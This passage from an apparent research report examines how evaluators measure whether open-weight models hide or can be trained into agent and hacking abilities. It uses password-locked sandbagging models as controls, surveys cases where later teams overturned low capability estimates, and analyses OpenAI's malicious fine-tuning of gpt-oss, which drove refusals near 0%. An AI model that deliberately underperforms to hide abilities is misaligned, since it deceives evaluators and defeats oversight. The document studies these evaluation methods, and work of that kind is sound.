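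With sixteen demonstrations, the average rose to 91.8% and the standard deviation fell to one point. An evaluator who used only four demonstrations and had time for one run would have had about a one-in-five chance of missing an ability that appeared reliably with sixteen. A report on a control should therefore give the number of runs that passed the mark as well as the average score.

### Few controls involve agent tasks

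Most of these experiments test single answers to questions, and there are very few published controls for tasks with many steps.

The closest example arose by accident. Developers made Goedel-Prover-V2 by training Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this training had almost eliminated the model's ability to use tools. On the main set of tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 4.6%.

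Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned the specialised model on 100 transcripts of a model searching a library of theorems and using the results in a proof. Its score rose to 83.8%, although the transcripts contained none of the benchmark's tools and used a different format for tool calls. Training on 1,000 or 18,000 transcripts gave no further improvement. They take the quick recovery and the transfer to unfamiliar tools as evidence that the mathematical training had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

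The trained model also made better use of tools over several steps. On ProofNet, a set of 186 theorem-proving problems, it solved 48 within 32 attempts each, compared with 40 before training. In 45 of those 48, the proof used a theorem that the search tool had returned.

An evaluator should be cautious about relying on a detection rate from this case. The benchmark consists largely of single function calls, which are much easier than a long task on a simulated computer. The recovery was also incomplete. When none of the available tools was relevant, Qwen3-32B correctly called none 80% of the time, but the retrained model did so only 22% of the time, probably because every transcript it had learned from included a tool call. An agent that calls tools it does not need could waste its turns and fail long tasks.

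The demonstrations were unusually good as well. The team generated transcripts for about 250,000 problems, kept around 18,000 that led to a correct proof using a retrieved theorem, and picked the best 100. Qwen3-32B, the specialised model's parent model, wrote the tool-using part of each transcript. A model can probably imitate examples in a style it once produced itself more easily than examples written by people or unrelated models. Most evaluators of a tool-like model have no such parent model to use.

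Accidental losses are also limited as controls because they can be used only after some method has recovered the ability. If the 100 transcripts had not worked, Chung and colleagues could not have told whether the procedure had missed the ability or the mathematical training had destroyed it. A set of such controls will therefore leave out the cases that no method could recover, and the detection rate will look higher than it is. A password avoids this problem because researchers can use it to check that the ability survives.

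### Turning a count into a detection rate

Suppose an evaluator runs the procedure on ten controls and it succeeds on nine. The best single estimate of q1 is 90%, but with only ten trials the exact 95% interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Kaur recommends for such counts) runs from about 55% to 99.7%. A true rate below 55% would very rarely produce nine or more successes, and a rate above 99.7% would very rarely produce a failure.

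After a failure on the real target, the probability that it has the ability also covers a wide range. If that probability was 50% before the test and the procedure produces no false successes, a failure lowers it to 9% at a detection rate of 90%, to 0.3% at the top of the interval, and to only 31% at the bottom. The table shows how this range narrows with more controls.

| Controls in which the procedure succeeded | 95% interval for the detection rate | Belief left after one failure, starting from 50% |
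|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 0% to 41% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% | 0.3% to 31% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 98.8% | 1% to 24% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 96.7% | 3% to 18% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95.1% | 5% to 15% |

An evaluator who needs a single figure can treat every value of q1 as equally likely before the controls, then update on the number of successes. Nine successes in ten give an average detection rate of 83%. One failure on the target then lowers a 50% belief that it has the ability to 14%, compared with 33% without controls. The controls matter even more when the target fails several times. With these control results, four independent failures bring the same 50% belief below 1%, while without controls it would take about a hundred.

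Most projects cannot demonstrate a very high detection rate. Kaur's regulator would need a rate of 99% to accept a single failed run, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300 controls without a miss. At 1,150 GPU-hours per run, as in the Manufactoria experiments, ten RL controls would take 11,500 GPU-hours, so an evaluator may be able to run only three or four. Three successes in three controls are compatible with a detection rate of 29%.

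All these figures assume independent controls. Ten controls made from the same base model with the same kind of lock will tend to succeed or fail together, and ten runs with different random seeds on a single model are even less informative. As a rough estimate using Kaur's correction for clustered tasks, five runs on each of two models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each model, provide about as much information as three independent controls. Controls from several model families, with different reasons for the hidden ability, are better.

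Estimating the false-success rate, q0, requires models known to lack the ability. The evaluator puts them through the same procedure and counts how many pass. If none of ten passes, the exact confidence interval still allows a q0 of up to 31%. With a q1 of 90%, using that figure raises the probability that a failing model has the ability from 9% to about 13%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared models, some of them password-locked, and another tried to identify which were hiding an ability. False successes were a problem. The second team classified one model in five correctly without training access and two in five with it. Looking for unusually large gains after training helped somewhat but risked false alarms.

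### Artificial locks may be too easy to undo

A detection rate measured on password-locked models is useful only if the target model resembles them. Kaur describes the validity of a control as a separate assumption, and Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that password-locked models are a valid control.

The locked models acquired the lock late, through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may easily undo such a shallow change. A further experiment tested this with very small models, with 18 million parameters, that had to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits. Some learned the task normally and acquired the lock afterwards, while others learned the lock from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to reach the same level of recovery, but they did eventually recover with a fairly small number of demonstrations.

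On two of the four main tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked model. Those examples could not have taught it to do better, so the training must have disturbed the lock, which is another sign that the locks were shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for only a small part of their main results.

The hidden ability was also unusually easy to elicit. For most tasks, the team first trained the strong model to do the task well, then trained the locked model to copy it. A tool-like model that has picked up fragments of agent behaviour from its pretraining data has had no such training. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate hiding, because training may need many more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model.

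These tests may overstate RL's effectiveness even more. The locked models had learned to imitate a weak model's attempts at the task, so they occasionally produced a success for RL to reinforce, whereas a real model might never produce one.

An evaluator can allow for some of this by making the controls harder than the real test. If the procedure will use 400 demonstrations on the target, the evaluator can give the controls 100. A procedure that still succeeds has a fourfold margin, which would cover the difference found in the small models. Nobody has shown that the same factor holds for agent tasks or for models thousands of times larger, so this margin is a minimum precaution. For RL, the evaluator can use controls that start with almost no successes, like the model locked to copy Pythia-1B on MATH.

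### A control for teaching

Password-locked models test how well a procedure reveals an ability the model already has, but the budget claim also depends on how well the procedure teaches a new one. One demonstration can unlock a model that already solves the problems, but it cannot teach terminal work to a model that has never done any. An evaluator who reports a 90% detection rate from locked models has therefore not measured whether outsiders could train the ability into a model that lacks it.

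A better control for the budget claim is a model that others have already trained into an agent. The evaluator runs the planned procedure on the original weights, from before that training. For example, several teams have trained Qwen3-32B past 20% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An evaluator testing a new tool-like model of about that size, with a pass mark of 20%, could first try the same procedure on Qwen3-32B. If the procedure fails there, it cannot match what outsiders are known to have achieved, so its failure on the new model is only weak evidence that outsiders would fail too.

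Qwen3-8B could serve in the same way for smaller models. Suppose an evaluator with a pass mark of 10% plans to train a new 8-billion-parameter model with RL similar to the OpenThoughts-Agent project's. The project's RL left Qwen3-8B below 10%, although other training has raised it above that. A trial run on Qwen3-8B would probably fail, so the evaluator would know to change the procedure before testing the new model.

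The control has to resemble the target, because a control that is easier to train makes the detection rate too high. The two should match in size, general skill and previous exposure to agent behaviour, since some developers include transcripts of it in pretraining. Qin and colleagues scored several base models on software bugs without changing the weights, and the ranking stayed the same after every model received the same light supervised fine-tuning. An evaluator could score the target and the candidate controls in this way and choose controls that start no higher than the target. If the procedure then turns those controls into agents but fails with the target, a flaw in the procedure is a less likely explanation.

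Even a well-matched control has biases. Teams tend to publish training that worked, so the models with a public record of success are probably the ones that respond best to training. Recipes also fit the models they were developed on. A procedure based on published work with Qwen models may do well on a Qwen control and badly on a target from another family, even if the target has equal potential. Including at least one control from a different family, ideally one that the recipe's developers did not use, would help expose this bias.

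This kind of control also shows only whether the evaluator's procedure can equal the best results outsiders have published so far, and better methods may appear after the release.

Running the controls before the target is the most efficient order, because a failed control can reveal a fault while there is still time and compute to fix it. If the evaluator then changes the procedure, the detection rate has to be measured on controls that played no part in the change, because the new version was built to succeed on the ones that prompted it.

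## Low estimates that later outside work overturned

Published results keep improving after an evaluator has run the positive controls. In several cases, a later team got a much higher score from a model whose published score was low, sometimes within weeks. Knowing which changes raised the scores and how long they took helps in judging how far a new negative result supports the budget claim.

The most useful cases are those in which both teams tested the same open-weight model, because published weights do not change. If the later team also switched to a newer model, some of the rise in score may come from the switch. The main tests below are SWE-bench Verified and CyberSecEval 2, which came up in earlier sections, and InterCode-CTF, which has 100 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. In each puzzle, the solver has to find a hidden string called a flag.

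| Model and test | Source of the low score | What changed | Before | After | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SWE-bench Verified | Earlier published work | Supervised fine-tuning on 13 datasets | 0.4% | 20.2% | About a year from the model's release |
| Qwen2.5-14B, average of five agent tasks | The team that raised it | RL | 27.2% | 67.7% | Same study, about a year after release |
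| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 36 InterCode-CTF tasks | The team that raised it | Better prompts, repeated attempts | 58% | At least 81% | Same study |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests in CyberSecEval 2 | Meta | Tools, instructions, repeated attempts | 5% | 100% | Two months |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | The team that raised it | New harness, five attempts | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | Some weeks |
| Gemini 1.0, then GPT-4o with o1-preview, InterCode-CTF | Google DeepMind | New models, harness and attempts | 24 of 81 | 81 of 85 | Nine months |

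Only Meta and Google DeepMind had presented their low scores as findings about what models could do. The other low scores were baselines that the later team measured itself or copied from earlier work, then tried to beat.

### Software bugs: better training data

Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, converted 13 existing datasets of agent behaviour into one format and used a mixture of them to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, released in autumn 2024. The 7-billion-parameter version solved two of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified before this training and 101 after it. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose from 2.2% to 40.3%, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong commercial model of 2024.

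Part of this came from a single dataset, SWE-smith. An earlier team had already used it alone to bring the 32-billion-parameter model to 40.2%, and the other data in the mixture added almost nothing at that size. The 7-billion-parameter model had reached 15.2% with SWE-smith alone, and the mixture added five points.

The 0.4% score supported the release claim. Nobody had trained the model before measuring it, so the score did not come from a failed elicitation attempt. An evaluator who used it to support the budget claim would have been proved wrong within about a year.

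Song and colleagues also report fine-tuning attempts that failed. Qwen3-8B solved 0.2% of the bugs after training on two datasets of coding exchanges, and 16.6% in the same harness after training on the mixture. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, solved 1.0% after training on SWE-smith and 10.4% after training on the mixture. An evaluator with a pass mark of 10% who had tried only the first training data for each model would have reported two negative results, although both models pass after training on the mixture.

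The length of the examples may explain the Qwen3-8B failure. Transcripts in the two coding datasets average four rounds of interaction, while those in SWE-smith average about 27, so the model had little training on long tasks before the test. Example length cannot explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed after training on SWE-smith, which brought Qwen3-8B to 11.0%. A dataset's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another of similar size.

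### Five agent tasks: RL without examples

In *AGENTRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of task at once: household chores described in text, database queries, questions about a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), operating-system commands and online shopping. They used reinforcement learning with no supervised warm-up. The 14-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 27.2% to 67.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 37.2% to 70.4%. On the household tasks, the smaller model rose from 8.7% to 91.5%. GPT-5, which they tested with prompting only, averaged 52.2% across the five kinds of task.

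The team added two techniques to standard RL. One makes attempts more varied by mixing actions from the current model and an older copy of it within each attempt. The other puts the learning signals from different tasks on the same scale so that no single task dominates. In a separate comparison, removing either technique lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average by four to six points. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on either technique alone, although nobody tested the model with both removed.

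The results also depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on online shopping alone, it scored 60.3% on shopping but 0.0% on the household tasks, down from 8.7% before training. An evaluator who trained the model only on shopping and tested it only on household tasks would have concluded that training made it a worse agent. A single model trained on all five tasks scored almost the same as five models each trained on one task.

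These gains were on new tasks of the kinds the model had practised. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which was not used in training, the 32-billion-parameter model rose only from 16.2% to 19.2%. The study is strong evidence that outsiders could train these models for a chosen set of tasks, but much weaker evidence that the training produced a general agent.

### Hacking puzzles on a small budget

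Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much someone could improve an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36. The model got no help from stronger models or human experts. After removing ten unsolvable InterCode-CTF tasks, they used 54 for development and 36 for testing. In the starting set-up, the model solved 58% of the test tasks on an average attempt. The best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 81%.

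With that method, the model rewrote its own instructions for the task after each failed attempt and tried again, without any fine-tuning. Simply repeating the attempts or allowing more turns also helped a great deal. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the development tasks raised its test score too. But after ten passes through this small set, its attempts were less varied than after five, so it gained less from retries.

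Part of the rise reflects a change in what the score measures. The starting figure is the success rate of one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The second measure is fair for puzzles that can be reset, but it overstates what the model could do against a live system that locks an account after a few wrong tries. Wei and colleagues therefore assess the two situations separately. They also recommend that evaluators raise the numbers of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped.

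Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests from 5% to 100%, a larger rise. Meta published CyberSecEval 2 in April 2024, and Google's security research team, Project Zero, reported the new scores about two months later. The model stayed the same, and a single attempt produced most of the rise, so the new tools and instructions mattered more than the retries. Meta had measured GPT-4 Turbo as a tool-like model that gave a single answer with no interaction, while Project Zero measured it as an agent that could act, see the result and act again.

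Project Zero also raised the score on a second group of tests, covering more advanced memory errors, from 24% to 76%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) quotes both results but does not name the models, so it is less certain that the second rise came from a single model.

### InterCode-CTF from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF scores are harder to interpret because the groups that published them used different models and task lists. The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 they used, or 29%. This matched Google's earlier report, *Gemini* (2023), which describes models that could solve entry-level challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. In September 2024, a system called EnIGMA solved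 72 of 100. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85, or 95%, using GPT-4o to act and OpenAI's o1-preview to plan.

The move from Gemini 1.0 to GPT-4o could in principle explain much of the rise from 29% to 95%. But when Turtayev and colleagues put GPT-4o in the benchmark's original set-up and gave it one attempt per task, it solved only 26 of 85, about the same share as Gemini 1.0. The rest of the rise has three parts:

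- Ten attempts per task instead of one brought GPT-4o to 43.
- A new set-up with five attempts, in which GPT-4o did both the acting and the planning, brought it to 79. The model wrote out its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through, had up to 30 turns and worked on a machine with more tools installed.
- Using o1-preview for the planning added two more tasks.

Nearly all of the rise therefore came from the set-up and the retries. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 71 tasks in the new set-up with o1-preview as planner. o1-preview alone solved 49 in the original set-up, although it had only one attempt at each task.

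Turtayev and colleagues did not test Gemini 1.0, so their result does not show how it would have scored in the better set-up. The result weakens the case for treating 29% as a limit on Gemini 1.0, but it does not overturn that estimate on the same model. EnIGMA's share of tasks solved is also hard to interpret, because their paper lists scores by system and not by model. The task lists differ too. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because these needed unavailable internet resources. If all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85 tasks, its score on that list would be 85%, which would close much of the gap to 95%.

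The model may also have seen some of the answers before. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an agent submitting flags that belonged to other tasks, so they asked it to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those tasks took only one or two turns, which they read as a sign that the tasks were easy. Even if all nine counted as failures, the best score would be 72 of 85, still far above 26. They suspect that partial leakage explains why GPT models started higher than Gemini on this benchmark.

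Newer work still mixes the effects of the model and the harness. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) examines specialised systems for testing web security, whose developers often change both at once. It reports runs of three ordinary coding agents with GPT-5 on the same 104 tasks, with a fresh random flag planted in each run so that a memorised one cannot help. The ordinary agents solved a large share of the tasks, and replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 in the same plain harness improved the results substantially. A low score from an old model followed by a high score from a new one is therefore little evidence of whether better elicitation could have raised the old model's score.

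### An early measurement of the room for improvement

In 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, tried to measure how much an agent's score could rise with further effort. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions that required research. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so the versions tested probably shared the same one.

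The base model solved 5% of the tasks. After OpenAI's further training, the June 2023 release solved 30% in the same simple harness, a gain about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then raised the score to 38% with changes that included better tools and a second model, trained on about 8,900 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This last gain was not statistically significant, because each score had a margin of error of about six points.

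METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. For an evaluator, the gain from that training matters more than the gain from later work. A tool-like model is closer to the 5% end of this comparison than the 30% end, so later work has more room to overturn a low score.

The results with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o seem to conflict with METR's tentative conclusion, because both models had already had extensive training and both gained far more than eight points from a better set-up. This is probably because METR's tasks allowed a single submission without feedback, whereas an agent solving hacking puzzles could test its answer and try again. METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too low. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not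 RL, and it never tried training the model on human demonstrations of good actions. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

### What the later teams had

Time was the most obvious advantage. METR had about ten days with o1-preview before its release, while Song and colleagues trained models that had been public for about a year. Two of their datasets, SWE-smith and the web-browsing dataset Go-Browse, date from 2025, after Alibaba published the first Qwen2.5-Coder models. An evaluator in autumn 2024 could have done everything right with the data then available and still missed what the 2025 data made possible.

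The later teams could also build on each other's work. Song and colleagues argue that the shortage of good agent training came from scattered, incompatible formats more than from a lack of data. With some outside contributors, they wrote about 4,900 lines of code to convert 13 datasets, a modest amount of work that let one team use the output of a dozen others. No pre-release evaluator can match the combined labour of everyone who will work on a popular open model.

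An outsider who wants an agent for one purpose can also train a model for that purpose alone and ignore the damage to its other abilities, as with the shopping model that could no longer do household tasks. A developer usually wants a model that stays good at everything, and an evaluator who tests a wide range of tasks has to spread the budget across them.

Finally, the later team starts from the first team's failures. Turtayev and colleagues read the logs of failed runs and found that agents often had the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They also installed the software packages the model kept trying to use, much as Mavrin did to close the gpt-oss leaderboard gap.

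Evaluators have some advantages over outside researchers, such as early access, help from the developer's engineers and often more compute. These advantages do not always help, since the outside work in these cases succeeded on small budgets. Eight GPU-hours were enough to raise Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score by more than 40%. The original set-up lacked a way for the model to learn from its failed attempts.

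### Why a negative result ages

A negative result depends on the methods available at the time of the test, but the budget claim also covers users who will work with newer methods for years afterwards. In the earlier example, a failure lowered a 50% belief to 9%. Suppose that the 9% covers only the methods available at the time, and that each year new methods let users turn 15% of the remaining models (an invented figure) into agents. With no new test, the belief should rise to about 23% after one year and about 34% after two. Belief in the ability should therefore rise over time even without new evidence about that particular model.

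The rate is probably highest soon after a new kind of model appears, while its users are still working out how to train it, and lower for an old model that many teams have already tried to improve. It also depends on the ability. Methods for coding improve quickly because coding has automatic checks and a steady supply of new training data. A task that few people train for may see little progress.

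How long a result stays useful also depends on how well the evaluator recorded it. If the record lists the methods tried, the budget and the date, a later reader can check whether a new method was already covered, which is impossible if the evaluator reported only that the model failed. For example, if the evaluator tried supervised fine-tuning on 2024 data, the release of SWE-smith is a specific reason to repeat the test.

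In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For most of the papers, they could compare the best model tested with the strongest one available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

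The size of that gap is uncertain because few papers give a test date. For papers without one, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points with an assumed delay of zero and 3.83 with a full year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52. The gap was positive under every assumption they tried.

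Among the papers available in full text, only 18.4% gave a test date. Of those that tested a model able to reason at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether this feature was on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had any. Readers need these facts to judge whether a reported failure is out of date. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested.

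Small omissions can also add up to a large effect. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine choices in a set-up, such as the harness, the tools and the reasoning setting. If each choice independently keeps 90% of a model's best performance, all nine together keep 39%. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, Gringras and Salahshoor describe a path from a published 80.8% down to about 10%. This is only a rough illustration, because they measured three of the nine steps on the benchmark itself and estimated the other six, and the three measured steps also involved a change to an older model.

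The audit acknowledges that it does not show that newer models or better settings would reverse the papers' conclusions. It also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20). If outdated models were the main source of negative conclusions, the negative papers should lag further behind. The audit concerns readers who take an old model's score for the current state of AI, whereas an open-weight evaluator worries about new methods applied to the same old model. In both cases, a result needs a date and a full description of the set-up.

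### How far the record can be trusted

The cases show that low estimates can be overturned, sometimes by a large margin and sometimes with modest resources. They cannot show how often low estimates are wrong, because a team that raises a score from 0.4% to 20.2% is more likely to publish than a team that tries for a month and gets 0.8%.

Suppose evaluators publish 100 low estimates and outsiders try to beat 40 of them, succeeding in 10 cases and failing in 30. If the outsiders publish nine of the successes and six of the failures, 60% of the published attempts are reversals. The true rate among the 40 attempts is 25%, so the published rate overstates it by more than a factor of two. The rate for the 60 estimates that nobody tried to beat is unknown.

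Outsiders also choose which models to work on. Qwen models appear throughout the fixed-model cases because they are popular, well documented and available in many sizes, and perhaps because they respond well to training. A less popular model may have the same potential, but fewer people will look for it.

Reversals may also be missing from the published record. Someone who turns a published model into an agent for fraud has no reason to write a paper about it, and a company that builds an agent for its own product may keep the method secret. These omissions make reversals look rarer than they are, which is the opposite bias, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

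Some low estimates have held up against serious attempts to raise them, though usually not against many. The fine-tuning that took the Qwen2.5-Coder models from almost nothing to 20% or more on software bugs raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1% on GAIA, a test of general research questions. GAIA questions often include images, which a text-only model cannot use, so part of this limit may come from the test. Training on a single narrower dataset lowered the GAIA score to 0.6%.

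The same training also brought limited progress in web browsing. On WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites such as shops and forums, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to 21.0%, 22.2% and 22.9%. This attempt did not overturn an estimate that none of them would pass 25%. The similar scores across model sizes could mean that the data or the harness limited performance, in which case a different team might still score higher.

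The best-tested low estimate is that Qwen3-8B would stay below 20% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It has held so far, with the model scoring between 4.9% and 13.0% after each of five published training procedures that used different data and methods. Five failures are much stronger evidence than one, though the teams shared some ideas and sources of data. OpenAI's own attempts to improve gpt-oss, covered in the next section, also added little.

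Other low estimates have not been overturned, but this is weak evidence that they are right if nobody has tried to overturn them. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a low estimate for a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model on tasks related to self-proliferation, the ability to copy itself to other machines and obtain resources. The model completed more intermediate steps than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but it completed no task from start to finish, not even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. The estimate would count as having held up only if a later team trained Gemma 2 27B for these tasks, with better methods, and still failed.

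To measure how often low estimates are overturned, researchers would have to choose a list of low scores before knowing which had been beaten, retest each one on the same weights with a fixed budget, and publish every result. None of the studies of reversals described here did this, so an evaluator cannot take a reversal rate from them for the odds formula.

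## A negative result examined: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss and published a study of how dangerous outsiders could make the model by training it further. OpenAI applied this method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning, to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, in biology and hacking. The results contributed to its decision to release the weights. The hacking result was negative, and the study includes enough detail to apply the checks from earlier sections.

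gpt-oss-120b could already act as an agent, so OpenAI set a higher pass mark than the ones in earlier examples. The team wanted to know whether more training could bring the model to "High" capability, a level that OpenAI defines in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. A model at that level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, for example by giving novices real help in making a known biological threat.

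### The assumed adversary and the training

OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, a strong RL system, the ability to collect training data for harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. At $4.50 an hour for an H100, roughly the price in the study by Wei and colleagues, $1 million buys about 220,000 GPU-hours, or about a tenth of the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives for the model's original training. The same amount would pay for about 190 runs as long as those on the Manufactoria puzzles. OpenAI's study does not state how much compute its own team used.

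The team simulated the adversary by training gpt-oss with the RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%. The other aimed to raise its skill in a particular field.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions, the same type of puzzle as in InterCode-CTF. The challenges included cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on web applications. The model worked in a terminal with hacking tools installed and could browse the web. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so the team asked OpenAI's o3 model to list websites with solutions and blocked those sites. The team also blocked pages that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

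The training challenges were high-school level, college level or unrated. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

A second test used five cyber ranges. In the hardest, the model had to break into an online shop by exploiting a database weakness, reusing leaked passwords and moving from one machine to the next. OpenAI compared all the scores with those of o3, which it had judged well below High capability in hacking.

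### A small gain and a row of zeros

After training, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but still within the confidence intervals of its old score. Every version scored below o3 on these challenges, with the trained version three points behind according to the model card. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints.

These scores already allow for retries. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge in 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of being counted as solving it.

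OpenAI's confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. They are labeled 95% intervals but run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores, which covers only the middle 90%. OpenAI also resampled only the attempts at each challenge, so the intervals leave out the variation that would come from using different challenges or repeating the training. The fine-tuning almost certainly did not produce a large gain, but there is not enough data to tell whether the small measured gain was real.

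OpenAI gives two reasons why hacking improved much less than biology. Most of the biology gains came from ending refusals and from browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either, because the trained model did not try it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%.

### More methods and more attempts

The team then tried three other ways to raise the hacking score, and none of them added more than four points.

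- Supervised fine-tuning. The team collected successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message, so that the text was closer to what it would write itself. Neither version helped.
- Choosing between actions. At each step, the model proposed several next actions and then picked the one it judged best. This brought only minor gains.
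- Many more attempts. The team estimated how many tries the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, and arrived at 367.

The last estimate comes from fitting a curve to the scores for smaller numbers of attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α measures how much each extra attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, so a model with a p of 7% needs all 367 to have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

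The figure of 367 could be too low or too high. The formula approaches 100% as k grows, which is right only if the model would eventually solve every challenge. If more than a quarter of them are beyond it, no number of attempts would reach 75%. The formula also leaves out learning between attempts. Wei and colleagues let a model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, and a user who did the same with gpt-oss might need far fewer attempts. OpenAI calls the estimate naive, and notes that hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

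### Training strength and settings

The study's training was strong. Few outside users have an RL system as good as OpenAI's, and a predecessor of o3 is a better source of demonstrations than most evaluators can get. The run also probably avoided the exploration failure that kept the Manufactoria runs at zero, because gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges before the extra training. Some tasks may have been too easy, since the model also learns nothing through RL from a challenge it solves every time. OpenAI does not report what share of the training challenges had both successes and failures.

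The settings are harder to grade. According to the model card, the team took advice from outside reviewers, then checked its settings with OpenAI's own researchers and changed them where necessary. The study does not list the settings it tried, the number of training steps or the rule for stopping, because OpenAI shared only high-level details to avoid helping adversaries. That is reasonable, but outsiders have to take the quality of the settings on trust. Stopping when the Cybench score levels off protects against reporting a model that has collapsed, but it could also end a run at a temporary plateau.

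OpenAI also does not describe using supervised fine-tuning as a warm-up for RL, and the order of training can matter a great deal. *T1* (2026) trained a model that already scored 43.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the benchmark of command-line tasks. One RL run from the original model, with a pass-or-fail reward, reached 47.2%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 49.4%, and the main recipe, which added RL after the supervised stage, reached about 64%. An evaluator who had tried only the first run would have reported a gain of 3.4 points and missed about 17 more. OpenAI could have missed a similar gain, although a predecessor of o3 is a strong teacher and training on its successes alone did not help.

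### What the tests could register

o3 scored higher than gpt-oss on the professional challenges by the same measure, so gpt-oss's low score cannot be explained by the challenges being too hard for every model. If the training had raised gpt-oss to o3's level or above, its score would have risen.

The zeros on the cyber ranges provide no such evidence. o3 also scored zero, so a floor effect could have hidden a real improvement in gpt-oss.

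OpenAI interprets the zeros differently. It expects a security professional could solve every range, and it treats poor performance as a strong sign that a model lacks skills needed for autonomous attacks. This is a fair argument about the models as tested, although OpenAI ran no human baseline. It does not extend to what another team could train gpt-oss to do, because no model has succeeded with that harness, which leaves open whether success with it is possible.

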